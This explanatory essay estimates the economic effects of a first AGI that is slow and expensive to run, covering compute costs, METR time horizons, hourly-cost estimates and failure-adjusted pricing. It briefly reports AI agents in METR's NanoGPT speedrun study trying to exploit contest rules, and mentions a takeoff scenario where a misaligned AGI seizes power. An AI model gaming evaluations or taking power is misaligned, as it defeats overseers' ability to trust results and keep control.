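# Estimating the economic effects of a first AGI that is slow and costly to run

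## What a slow and costly first AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a set of systems working together, that can do virtually any cognitive task a human professional can do. Cognitive tasks include everything a person could do remotely and the mental part of physical jobs. For a plumber, the mental part includes working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next, but not turning the wrench. Economists and AI researchers have tried for some years to estimate how such a system would affect output, wages and employment.

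Many forecasts assume that the first AGI will cost far less than a human worker, so that its owner can run as many copies as there is work for. Less attention has gone to the possibility that it might work slowly, fail often and cost as much as a human professional or more. It would then be a scientific achievement for some time before it had much effect on the economy. The size of that effect would depend on the price of an hour of its work, the number of copies that the available chips can run, and how fast the price falls and the number of copies grows.

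### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Forecasters call the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative "takeoff". Tom Davidson distinguishes two kinds in his *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the arrival of AGI, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the economy grows around that time.

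Davidson mainly measures capability takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. Open Philanthropy's summary gives a median of 2.9 years across his simulations, with a tenth of them under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. He measures impact takeoff using gross domestic product (GDP), for instance by how long annual world GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

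Capability takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. It is faster if AI abilities improve very quickly but regulation and safety concerns keep the systems out of most workplaces, and those barriers weaken only over decades. Impact takeoff can be faster if organisations adopt advanced systems with much shorter delays than they adopted earlier ones, because the effects of many years of progress then reach the economy in a short time. In Davidson's extreme version, regulation blocks nearly all economic use until a misaligned AGI, one with aims its makers did not intend, suddenly takes power by force.

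A high running cost also limits AGI's economic impact, though it works differently from regulation. Few buyers will pay $300 for work that a person does equally well for $100. Once the price drops below the wage, many may switch within a short time, so a high running cost can make the impact both later and more sudden.

Davidson's framework covers part of this. He distinguished AI that can perform a task from AI that can automate it, which also requires enough chips to replace everyone now doing the task. An AI that could do half of all cognitive tasks, on hardware that could run only one copy, would automate almost nothing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a study of the long-run economy after AGI, also separates feasibility from quantity. In that study, AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, and growth then comes from having more of that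 power. Davidson's framework gives little attention to price. His measure of what AI can do leaves out cost because he expected AI to undercut human workers as soon as it could do their tasks.

### Training compute and inference compute

Whether he was right about that depends on where a developer spends its computing power, or compute. Training compute is the computing power that goes into creating a model. Inference compute is what it takes to run the finished model. (Developers also need experiment compute, for testing research ideas apart from the main training run.) Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a rough formula for the total over a model's life:

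total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Post-training is the tuning done after the main training run. Once the model is deployed, d is the number of questions users ask it and I is the number of tokens it generates per answer. Ord's round figures for a GPT-4-class model are N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. The main training run then takes 10²⁵ units of compute and each answer takes 10¹⁵, so after ten billion answers, running the model has used more compute than the main training run. Commercial systems apparently tend to exceed that number of answers.

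A developer who wants better answers can spend more on training, which is paid for once, or on inference, which is paid for on every task. Using ten times the training compute raises the cost of each answer only about threefold if the increase is split equally between more parameters and more data. The developer can instead keep the same model and have it generate far more text per question. According to the studies Ord cites, a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves performance about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. Matching a tenfold training increase through inference alone would therefore make each answer about 10 to 100 times as expensive.

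On the older expectation, AGI emerges mainly from an enormous training run, and the chips used for training can immediately run a vast number of cheap copies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, describes powerful AI whose training hardware can run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Davidson reached a similar picture by arithmetic. A common estimate puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a chip that managed 10¹⁴ rented for about $1 an hour, so ten such chips would run a brain's worth of computation for $10 an hour. In his model, training AGI also takes so much hardware that developers are close to being able to run a billion copies when they finish. The $10 figure assumes that the first AGI needs no more computation than a brain does. Davidson conceded in a footnote that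 the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, and wrote that the date when automation becomes profitable is more meaningful in that case.

On the newer expectation, training alone falls short of general ability, and the developer closes the gap with heavy inference compute. The system works through each problem at length, drops approaches that fail, checks its drafts, and perhaps runs several copies on the same task. It does this for every task, so each copy is expensive to run and, as Ord argued, fewer copies can run at once. AGI could then exist, and outsiders could examine it, while human professionals still did the same work for less.

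Reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate work before they answer, made this second picture a serious possibility. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, with charts showing that scores in a difficult mathematics competition rose with the compute used to answer each question as well as with the compute used in training. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplied the compute by the same factor. On a set of abstract puzzles, o1's successor, o3, used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, and its scores had still not levelled off.

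80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI forecasting, points out that developers could move from no thinking time to about a minute, but that the world does not have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes on ordinary questions. That supports the idea that an AGI built on long thinking would be scarce. But it also suggests that longer thinking was partly a one-time gain, so it may not be enough to reach AGI. Developers can also have a slow, expensive version of a model produce good answers, then train the next model to give those answers directly. If this works well, the expensive version runs only inside the laboratory and customers use a cheap system.

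Costs would also vary by task. A user can spend 1,000 times the normal inference compute on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on tasks that don't need long deliberation. A costly first AGI would probably be expensive for some work and cheap for much of the rest, so any single price for it is an average.

### Speed, cost and reliability

Forecasts often merge three properties that can vary separately: speed (clock time per task), cost (money per task) and reliability (the share of tasks the system does correctly). AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a study of how AI might come to automate AI research, defines its first milestone as a system that does the job of the best human coder "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". A system that matched that coder but cost twice the coder's salary would miss the milestone, though its arrival would still be newsworthy. The essay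 *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* instead treats cost, quality and adoption as separate problems, each with its own schedule.

Developers can trade these properties against one another. Running ten attempts at a task in parallel costs ten times as much as running one and takes no longer, and it raises reliability if somebody can tell which attempt is right. But several properties can improve together from one model to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives OpenAI's results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. These results cover reliability and speed but not price, which a buyer would need to know to tell whether either model is worth using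 in place of a person.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a related distinction between capability and efficiency in AI research. Capability, in his model, is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is the AI's research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. A slow and costly first AGI has high capability and low efficiency. In the model, once AI can do a large enough share of the tasks, total research capacity is L + X, where L is the number of human researchers and X is the number of researcher-equivalents that the compute can supply. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and compute for the equivalent of 100 more would increase its research capacity by 10%, even if its AI could do practically everything the researchers do.

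Some people think AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said outright that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) noted that he offered no definition, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Astra doesn't meet the conventional definitions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

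This disagreement is partly about how to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes several definitions, including one from psychometrics on which GPT-5 scores 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the same system can count as AGI or not, depending on which test is used.

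An economic estimate requires a price, a speed, a success rate and a stock of compute, and it comes out the same whether or not the system is called AGI. The range of work the system can do does matter, because a system that could do only half of cognitive work could replace people only in that half and would have a smaller effect on output.

### The example system

Nobody has measured an undisputed AGI, so the inputs below describe a hypothetical one, called the example system. It is not a forecast or a description of any product. The inputs are round numbers that make the system clearly more expensive than a human.

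| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of a human professional | $100 an hour |
| Hourly cost of the AI (what it costs to attempt work that takes a skilled human one hour) | $300 |
| Speed | Half human speed |
| Reliability | Success on half of the tasks that take a human 8 hours |
| Checking a result | One eighth of the task's human time |
| Developer's compute | $20 billion a year |
| Developer's human researchers | 2,000 |

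In this example, a professional completes a task in an 8-hour working day at a cost of $800. The example system needs 16 hours and $2,400 for one attempt at the same task, and a person must then spend an hour checking the result, which is good only half the time. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. At the usual rate of 50%, the example system has a time horizon of 8 hours.

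The system counts as AGI because it can attempt nearly any kind of professional task and succeeds often enough to be useful, provided that a second attempt has a fair chance of succeeding where the first one failed. A strict reader may still doubt that a system with this failure rate should be called AGI.

The estimate then runs through these steps:

1. Compare the $300 hourly cost with what real AI systems cost to run.
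2. Add failures, checking and delay. This gives the cost per accepted result: all spending on attempts, failures and checking, divided by the number of results that pass the check.
3. Count the workers that the compute can run, in worker-years of 2,000 hours of human-equivalent work.
4. Work out what that many additional workers do to output, wages and jobs.
5. Estimate how long the system stays more expensive than people.
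6. Divide the developer's compute between improving AI and serving customers. The fraction that goes to improving AI is the research share.
7. Estimate how far the system, working alongside the 2,000 researchers, speeds up its own improvement. A large speed-up would also shorten the expensive period.

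## Measure what an hour of AI work costs

An AI's hourly cost is the cost of its attempt at a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need for that task, however long the AI takes. The example system takes 16 hours and $2,400 to attempt a task that would take a skilled person 8 hours, so its hourly cost is $300, although it costs only $150 for each hour it runs.

An evaluator can measure this for a real system in four steps:

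1. Collect tasks and time skilled people doing them.
2. Have the AI attempt every task, and record what each attempt has cost when it succeeds or stops.
3. For each level of spending, work out the time horizon the AI would reach if it had to stop there.
4. Divide the spending by that time horizon, in hours.

The cost of an hour of AI work changes with the level of spending, so this measurement gives a curve. Much of the disagreement about AI costs comes from people looking at different points on such a curve.

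The best-known timed tasks belong to METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do unaided. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps.) According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires people with about five years' experience on average in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, asks them to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable timings, so it uses expert estimates.

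METR thinks these times are probably too long, because the contractors know much less about each task than someone who does such work every day. That makes an AI look cheaper than it is. If a person who already knew the project could do the example system's 8-hour task in 4 hours, the same $2,400 would come to $600 an hour. The correction may be smaller, since the AI also starts without that background and might cost less to run if given it.

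### Why the total bill misleads

Dividing an evaluator's total spending on a benchmark run by the human hours doesn't give a reliable hourly cost, because the total depends partly on how cautious the evaluator was. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* recounts that he asked METR for its spending data in 2025 for a similar purpose, and METR told him the totals wouldn't work. METR's published time horizons are supposed to show the best a model can do at any price, so METR lets each model continue until its performance has clearly levelled off. Sometimes the run stops soon after that point, and sometimes it uses many times more compute than the result required.

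METR, for example, allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, 32 million tokens per attempt. This was the largest budget METR had used up to then, and it found that tokens beyond the first 5 million made only a modest difference. Dividing the cost of all 32 million tokens by the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes could therefore overstate the hourly cost of nearly the same performance about sixfold. The budget was large partly because OpenAI's interface lacked an option that METR's setup normally used, so every action took more tokens.

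### The cheapest point and the saturation point

Ord instead worked from a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots each model's time horizon against the money available per task, with human software engineers for comparison. The human line is almost straight because an 8-hour job costs about eight times as much as a 1-hour job, while the models' curves climb and then flatten.

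He first drew lines of constant hourly cost. If C is the cost of a task and T is the time horizon in hours, the hourly cost is h = C/T. Taking logarithms gives

log T = log C − log h

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so each value of h appears as a straight line with a slope of 1, with cheaper values further to the left.

Ord next found the line that just touches each model's curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest where they touch, at what he calls its "sweet spot". Just before the sweet spot, spending 10% more extends the time horizon by more than 10%, so the hourly cost falls. After it, the same increase extends the time horizon by less than 10%, so the hourly cost rises.

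Finally, Ord marked a saturation point where the curve's slope has dropped to one tenth, so 10% more spending buys only 1% more time horizon. He admits that one tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat. If the slope stayed at one tenth, doubling spending would lengthen the time horizon by about 7% and raise the hourly cost by about 87%.

Suppose the example system reaches its saturation point at $2,400 per attempt. Spending another $240 would extend its time horizon from 8 hours to only about 8 hours and 5 minutes. A buyer who looked only at the average cost would see it rise from $300 to about $327 per human hour, and would miss that the extra five minutes cost around $3,000 per human hour.

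Ord's figures, published in December 2025, cover models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Worker | Point on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Full time horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
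| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |

At their cheapest points, all the models cost less than the engineer, some of them 300 times less. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost as much as the engineer or more. By these figures, GPT-5 needed about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour one, a 24-fold increase in cost for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance was rising, so AI might be able to do a job some time before it was economical to use.

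Ord had several doubts about his own numbers. OpenAI's models looked puzzlingly expensive beside those of Anthropic and xAI, and METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, an older model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower, and warned against relying on the finding that o3 cost more than a person. The chart covered only a few models, and he didn't calculate a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date. It is also hard to tell where some curves flatten, because they jump at the end, when the model submitted its answer just before its budget ran out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has added that every model in the comparison was state of the art at its release, so the data don't show how much cheaper a given ability becomes later.

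A more basic objection is that the horizontal axis of METR's chart shows a spending limit, which is the same for every task, and most tasks end well below it. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that longer tasks naturally take more computation, so the cost per task can rise without the cost per hour of human work rising. A companion analysis on Redwood Research's blog used METR's records of individual attempts. GPT-5 needs a limit above $10 per task to reach a time horizon between one and two hours, but its successful attempts at tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. The high limit matters mostly for a few much longer tasks, and successes on those raise the time horizon. By this count, models working at their time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a human would.

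Buyers pay for what an attempt uses, not for its limit, so this is closer to a real bill than Ord's method. But the 3% comes from successful attempts, and a model probably succeeds on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failures raises the figure noticeably for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were expensive. The true figure for 2025 models is probably above 3% but below Ord's highest figures.

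### METR's comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun

Time horizons are measured on tasks that an AI either passes or fails. METR (2026) tried a different comparison, using a research problem on which every small improvement counts. The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

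METR first estimated what this progress costs when people do it. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate how many hours each contribution took, based on the code and the discussion around it. The model's totals for those six records were 37% below the contributors' figure, so METR scaled the model's estimates up and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

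The true cost of the human work could be much higher or lower. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed, and people tend to misremember such time. The estimate also leaves out another 500 hours that one contributor estimates he spent on background thinking and conversation over the year, the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and a few thousand dollars of chip time for each of the two contributors.

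Six AI models then worked on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each had a budget of $10,000 over five days and 32 H100 chips for its experiments. The budget covered both the model's running cost and the chips, and in most runs the experiments took 70–90% of it. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

METR summarises each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the AI and a human would have made the same progress. The AI makes more progress for the money than a human on smaller budgets, and less on larger ones. The expenditure horizon is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x), where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the improvements that the AI and a human achieve by spending x dollars.

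GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR reran their solutions. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of these two models' ideas good enough to accept, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". The acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other ideas were attempts to exploit the rules, such as stopping the training as soon as the small model touched the target.

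These results can be roughly converted into hourly costs. METR estimates that a 1.5% gain is worth about 24 hours of human work, so if Opus 4.8 used its full $10,000, it cost a little over $400 an hour. The same calculation gives $625 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 had already made most of its gain by the time it had spent $3,300, the point at which, by definition, it cost the same as a person. The remaining $6,700 or so bought a few tenths of a percent at most. Stopping the run earlier would have given a far lower hourly cost for the same model.

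The expenditure horizon also depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If 1% of progress costs $1,000 in human work, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls to $120. At $10,000, it rises to $14,400, which is more than a run was allowed to spend. METR's agents probably ran more experiments than they needed because they had the chips to themselves the whole time. METR expects a leaner setup would cut the cost of each improvement without changing the expenditure horizons much.

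Agents can still beat human records when more is spent on them. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on another branch of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The two agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At $2 an hour, that chip time would cost $28,000, before any charge for the models. METR's human estimate doesn't apply directly to a count of steps, but this looks expensive for a 2% improvement.

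METR's results are already behind the newest models. The Decoder's news report on the study, *METR introduces a new metric*, notes that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were not among the six models.

### Cost figures for newer models

Most cost figures for 2026 models are per task or per test run, so they can't be compared directly with an hourly wage. They do show how quickly costs rise near the top of a model's range.

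*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, gives the most recent figures. At list prices, the models averaged $48 and 94 minutes of model time per task, and the strongest was by far the most expensive. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't. Unsolved tasks accounted for most of every model's cost, and the next step of the estimate deals with them. Later solutions were also more expensive. One found in the third hour cost $708, compared with $90 for one found in the first.

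Quality has a similar effect on price. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares agents on AI research tasks in tests run in June and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, so a score about 2% higher cost more than five times as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro did somewhat worse and cost $4.30.

But returns don't always diminish like this. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests agents at writing training tasks for other models. With the model Kimi K3, a longer session cost 3.4 times as much and produced about three times as many usable tasks, at around $12 each either way. Such work consists of many separate pieces, and an agent can keep producing them at the same cost. The steep rise in cost seems to occur on single problems near the limit of what the agent can do.

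### Choices that change the answer

Two competent evaluators could report hourly costs for the same system that differ tenfold or more, depending on a handful of choices.

The two 2026 tests that compare whole tasks both use public list prices, which are the right basis for a customer deciding whether to hire an AI or a person. A developer using its own model pays for chips, power and buildings without the profit margin, but it also gives up whatever customers would have paid to use those chips. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, as Prime Intellect's did, running the AI costs very little extra. The example system's developer sells at cost, so $300 is both its own cost and the customer's price. With a 50% markup, customers would pay $450, but the developer's chips could still run the same number of copies.

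The relative cost of an AI system depends on which human wage it is compared with. The example system costs 2.5 times as much as Ord's engineer ($120 an hour), twice as much as METR's junior AI researcher ($150), and three times as much as the professional in the example ($100). The fair comparison is with the full cost of whoever would otherwise do the work, including any benefits and office space the employer pays for.

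A model's results depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it the task and runs its tools. In METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though METR couldn't make the comparison perfectly even. If spending were the same with both, an hour of work would cost almost three times as much with the Codex scaffold. Technical faults can matter even more. In *AutoDataBench*, GLM-5.3 cost $746.55 to run because a cache, which reduces the charge for rereading the same text, never switched on. With a working cache, it would have cost about $168.

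The evaluator must also decide whether to count the cost of experiments. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure an agent's ability, recommends including every cost, not only that of running the model. Experiments added little to the cost of the most expensive agent in *InferenceBench* (2026), a test of making language models run faster. A full set of 12 runs cost up to $1,650, of which only about $48 was for chips. On the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up most of the cost.

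**Which point on the curve.** METR's review lists several candidates and mostly declines to pick a favourite. One is to fix a standard of work and compare what a person and an AI each spend to reach it. For an 8-hour task, before counting failures, that is $800 against $2,400, so the example system gives a third of the value for money. Another is to find the budget at which using the AI saves the most:

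largest saving = max over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x]

Here s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) is what a person would have to spend to match the AI's result. The saving can be well above zero even if the AI costs more than a person at its full time horizon. For example, Ord's figures put o3 at $40 an hour on the tasks that suited it best and $350 an hour at its full time horizon. The example system could also save money on short jobs if its lowest hourly cost were below $100.

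AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that older models soon stopped benefiting from larger budgets on cybersecurity tasks, but that since November 2025, newer ones have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The Decoder reported that in AISI's later tests, time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days with a smaller budget. A low spending limit can therefore make a model look cheaper and less capable than it would with a higher limit. For the strongest models, the human hours are also uncertain, because METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

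The example system's $300 an hour is its cost at the full 8-hour time horizon, including tools and experiments. That is close to Ord's figure for o3 and somewhat below the roughly $400 to $625 for complete runs on the NanoGPT speedrun. It is perhaps a hundred times the cost implied by Redwood Research's count for 2025 models. A first AGI could quite possibly cost $300 an hour, but only if it did most of its work near the limit of its abilities, where today's agents are also expensive.

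## Adjust the cost for failures and slowness

The hourly cost is the price of attempts, but a buyer wants results, and some attempts fail. Let a be the cost of one attempt, c the cost of checking it, and p the share of attempts that succeed. With p = 0.5, the first success comes on the first attempt half the time, on the second a quarter of the time and on the third an eighth of the time, which averages out at two attempts. In general the average is 1/p, so

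cost per accepted result = (a + c) / p

For an 8-hour task, the example system has a = $2,400, c = $100 and p = 0.5. An accepted result therefore costs $5,000, compared with $800 for the human professional.

The formula also shows when an attempt is worth making if a person can take over after a failure. The buyer pays a + c for the attempt and, with probability 1 − p, the human price H as well. Trying the AI first saves money only if a + c + (1 − p)H < H, which rearranges to (a + c)/p < H. In the example, making one attempt and hiring a human if it fails costs $2,900 on average. That is cheaper than retrying until an attempt succeeds, but much more expensive than hiring the human from the start.

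The formula is right only if the checker catches every failure and a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Real agents don't fully meet either condition.

### How success falls with task length

The example system's 50% success rate applies to 8-hour tasks, so costing other lengths requires a curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. He found that METR's data fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work in the task. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length T is

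p = 2^(−T/h)

The time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, since doubling the length squares the success rate. Ord tentatively suggested that this happens because a long task is a chain of steps in which failing any step ruins the whole, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

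Each human-hour of a task costs $300 to attempt and $12.50 to check, so for the example system

cost per accepted result = $312.50 × T × 2^(T/8)

A human costs $100 × T for a task of T hours. The AI has a 92% chance of succeeding at a 1-hour task, which costs about $341 with the AI and $100 with a human. The ratio of AI cost to human cost doubles with every 8 hours added to the task. A 40-hour task, a working week for a person, costs $400,000 with the AI and $4,000 with a human.

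Better reliability lowers the cost of long tasks more than cheaper computing does. Halving the price of the system's attempts would cut the cost of the 40-hour task to $208,000, while doubling the system's time horizon to 16 hours would cut it to about $71,000. These figures assume an hourly cost of $300 for tasks of every length, though it would probably be lower for short ones.

The human figures are slightly too low because people also fail. Ord read METR's chart of its human contractors as showing a success rate of about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. However, METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, explains that contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If the professional in the example succeeded 80% of the time and also needed an hour of checking, an 8-hour result would cost $1,125, and the AI would cost about four times as much instead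 of six.

### Splitting the task into checked pieces

If the 8-hour task divides into eight 1-hour pieces, and someone checks each piece before the next begins, the total is 8 × $341, or about $2,730, a little over half the cost of doing the task in one go. The saving comes entirely from the checks, which limit the work wasted by a mistake to one hour instead of up to eight. Without checks, eight pieces in a row have the same 50% chance of all being right as the undivided task.

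If dividing the work were free, smaller pieces would save more, down to a minimum total of $2,500. But usually somebody has to specify each piece. If that took 15 minutes of a professional's time, or $25 per piece, the total would be lowest with eight or nine pieces, at about $2,925.

Many tasks can't be split this way. METR tries to fill its test suite with coherent tasks, and it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can list the pieces of such a task in advance. Splitting also fails if a piece can't be judged until the whole is finished, as with a design decision whose faults appear only under heavy use. It also fails if explaining the background to a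 new worker takes as long as doing the piece.

### Weibull and other curves

The exponential rise in cost depends on the constant failure rate, and Ord no longer believes in it. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds a shape parameter, k, and can be written as

p = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. It implies that agents should do better than his original model predicts on tasks longer than their time horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

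METR uses a third curve, p = 1/(1 + (T/h)^β), where β sets how steeply the success rate falls. The expected number of attempts is then 1 + (T/h)^β, which grows as a power of T rather than exponentially. The table gives the example system's cost per accepted result under each curve.

| Task length | Human | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $341 | $381 | $352 |
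| 8 hours | $800 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $20,000 | $14,300 | $15,000 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $400,000 | $77,200 | $75,000 |

The choice of curve makes little difference to the estimated cost of tasks up to a couple of days long, but a fivefold difference for a week's work. Even on METR's softer curve, a week's work costs almost 19 times the human price, so long unaided tasks remain uneconomical for a system this expensive. Hamilton's comparison doesn't settle which curve is right, since the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and METR's curve for seven others.

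A Weibull k below 1 also doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail each minute as they work. Such a value could arise if every task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were riskier per minute than others. The agent would fail most of the risky tasks even when they were short, and its successes on long tasks would come mainly from the safe ones. The average success curve would then flatten even though the failure rate never fell within any task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no such curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

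Zhao's alternative is to use repeated runs of the same task. With a constant failure rate, the chance of completing a 1-hour task twice in a row equals the chance of completing a 2-hour task once. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the chance of two 1-hour successes should instead match the chance of completing one task longer than 2 hours. Zhao found no AI model for which METR's data clearly showed this. Five leading models in METR's older dataset showed the opposite pattern, suggesting that failure rates rise during a task or that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. In the newer dataset, that result disappears if only tasks with timed human attempts are counted. The paper is a single-author preprint whose mathematics came largely from AI assistants, though Zhao checked the proofs. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions,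 also found that failures accelerate, and it advises operators to expect less from agents than a constant failure rate would imply.

The distinction affects the cost of splitting a task. If agents become less likely to fail the longer they work, each new piece returns them to the stage where failure is most likely. With k = 0.6, the eight checked pieces then cost about $3,050 instead of $2,730.

### The gap between 50% and 80% horizons

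The half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, so the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | Reported 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
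| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, came close to the prediction, and Ord used it to support his model. But on METR's original suite, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was at most 0.19, if Blockchain News reported its 80% horizon correctly. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15, which would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. This is closer but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low, humanlike k because its ratio was so low, and he wrote that he was puzzled when Hamilton's fit gave it an ordinary one.

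Part of the gap may be noise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the bottom of that range the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR also derives both horizons from one fitted two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements, and an AI model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on long tasks.

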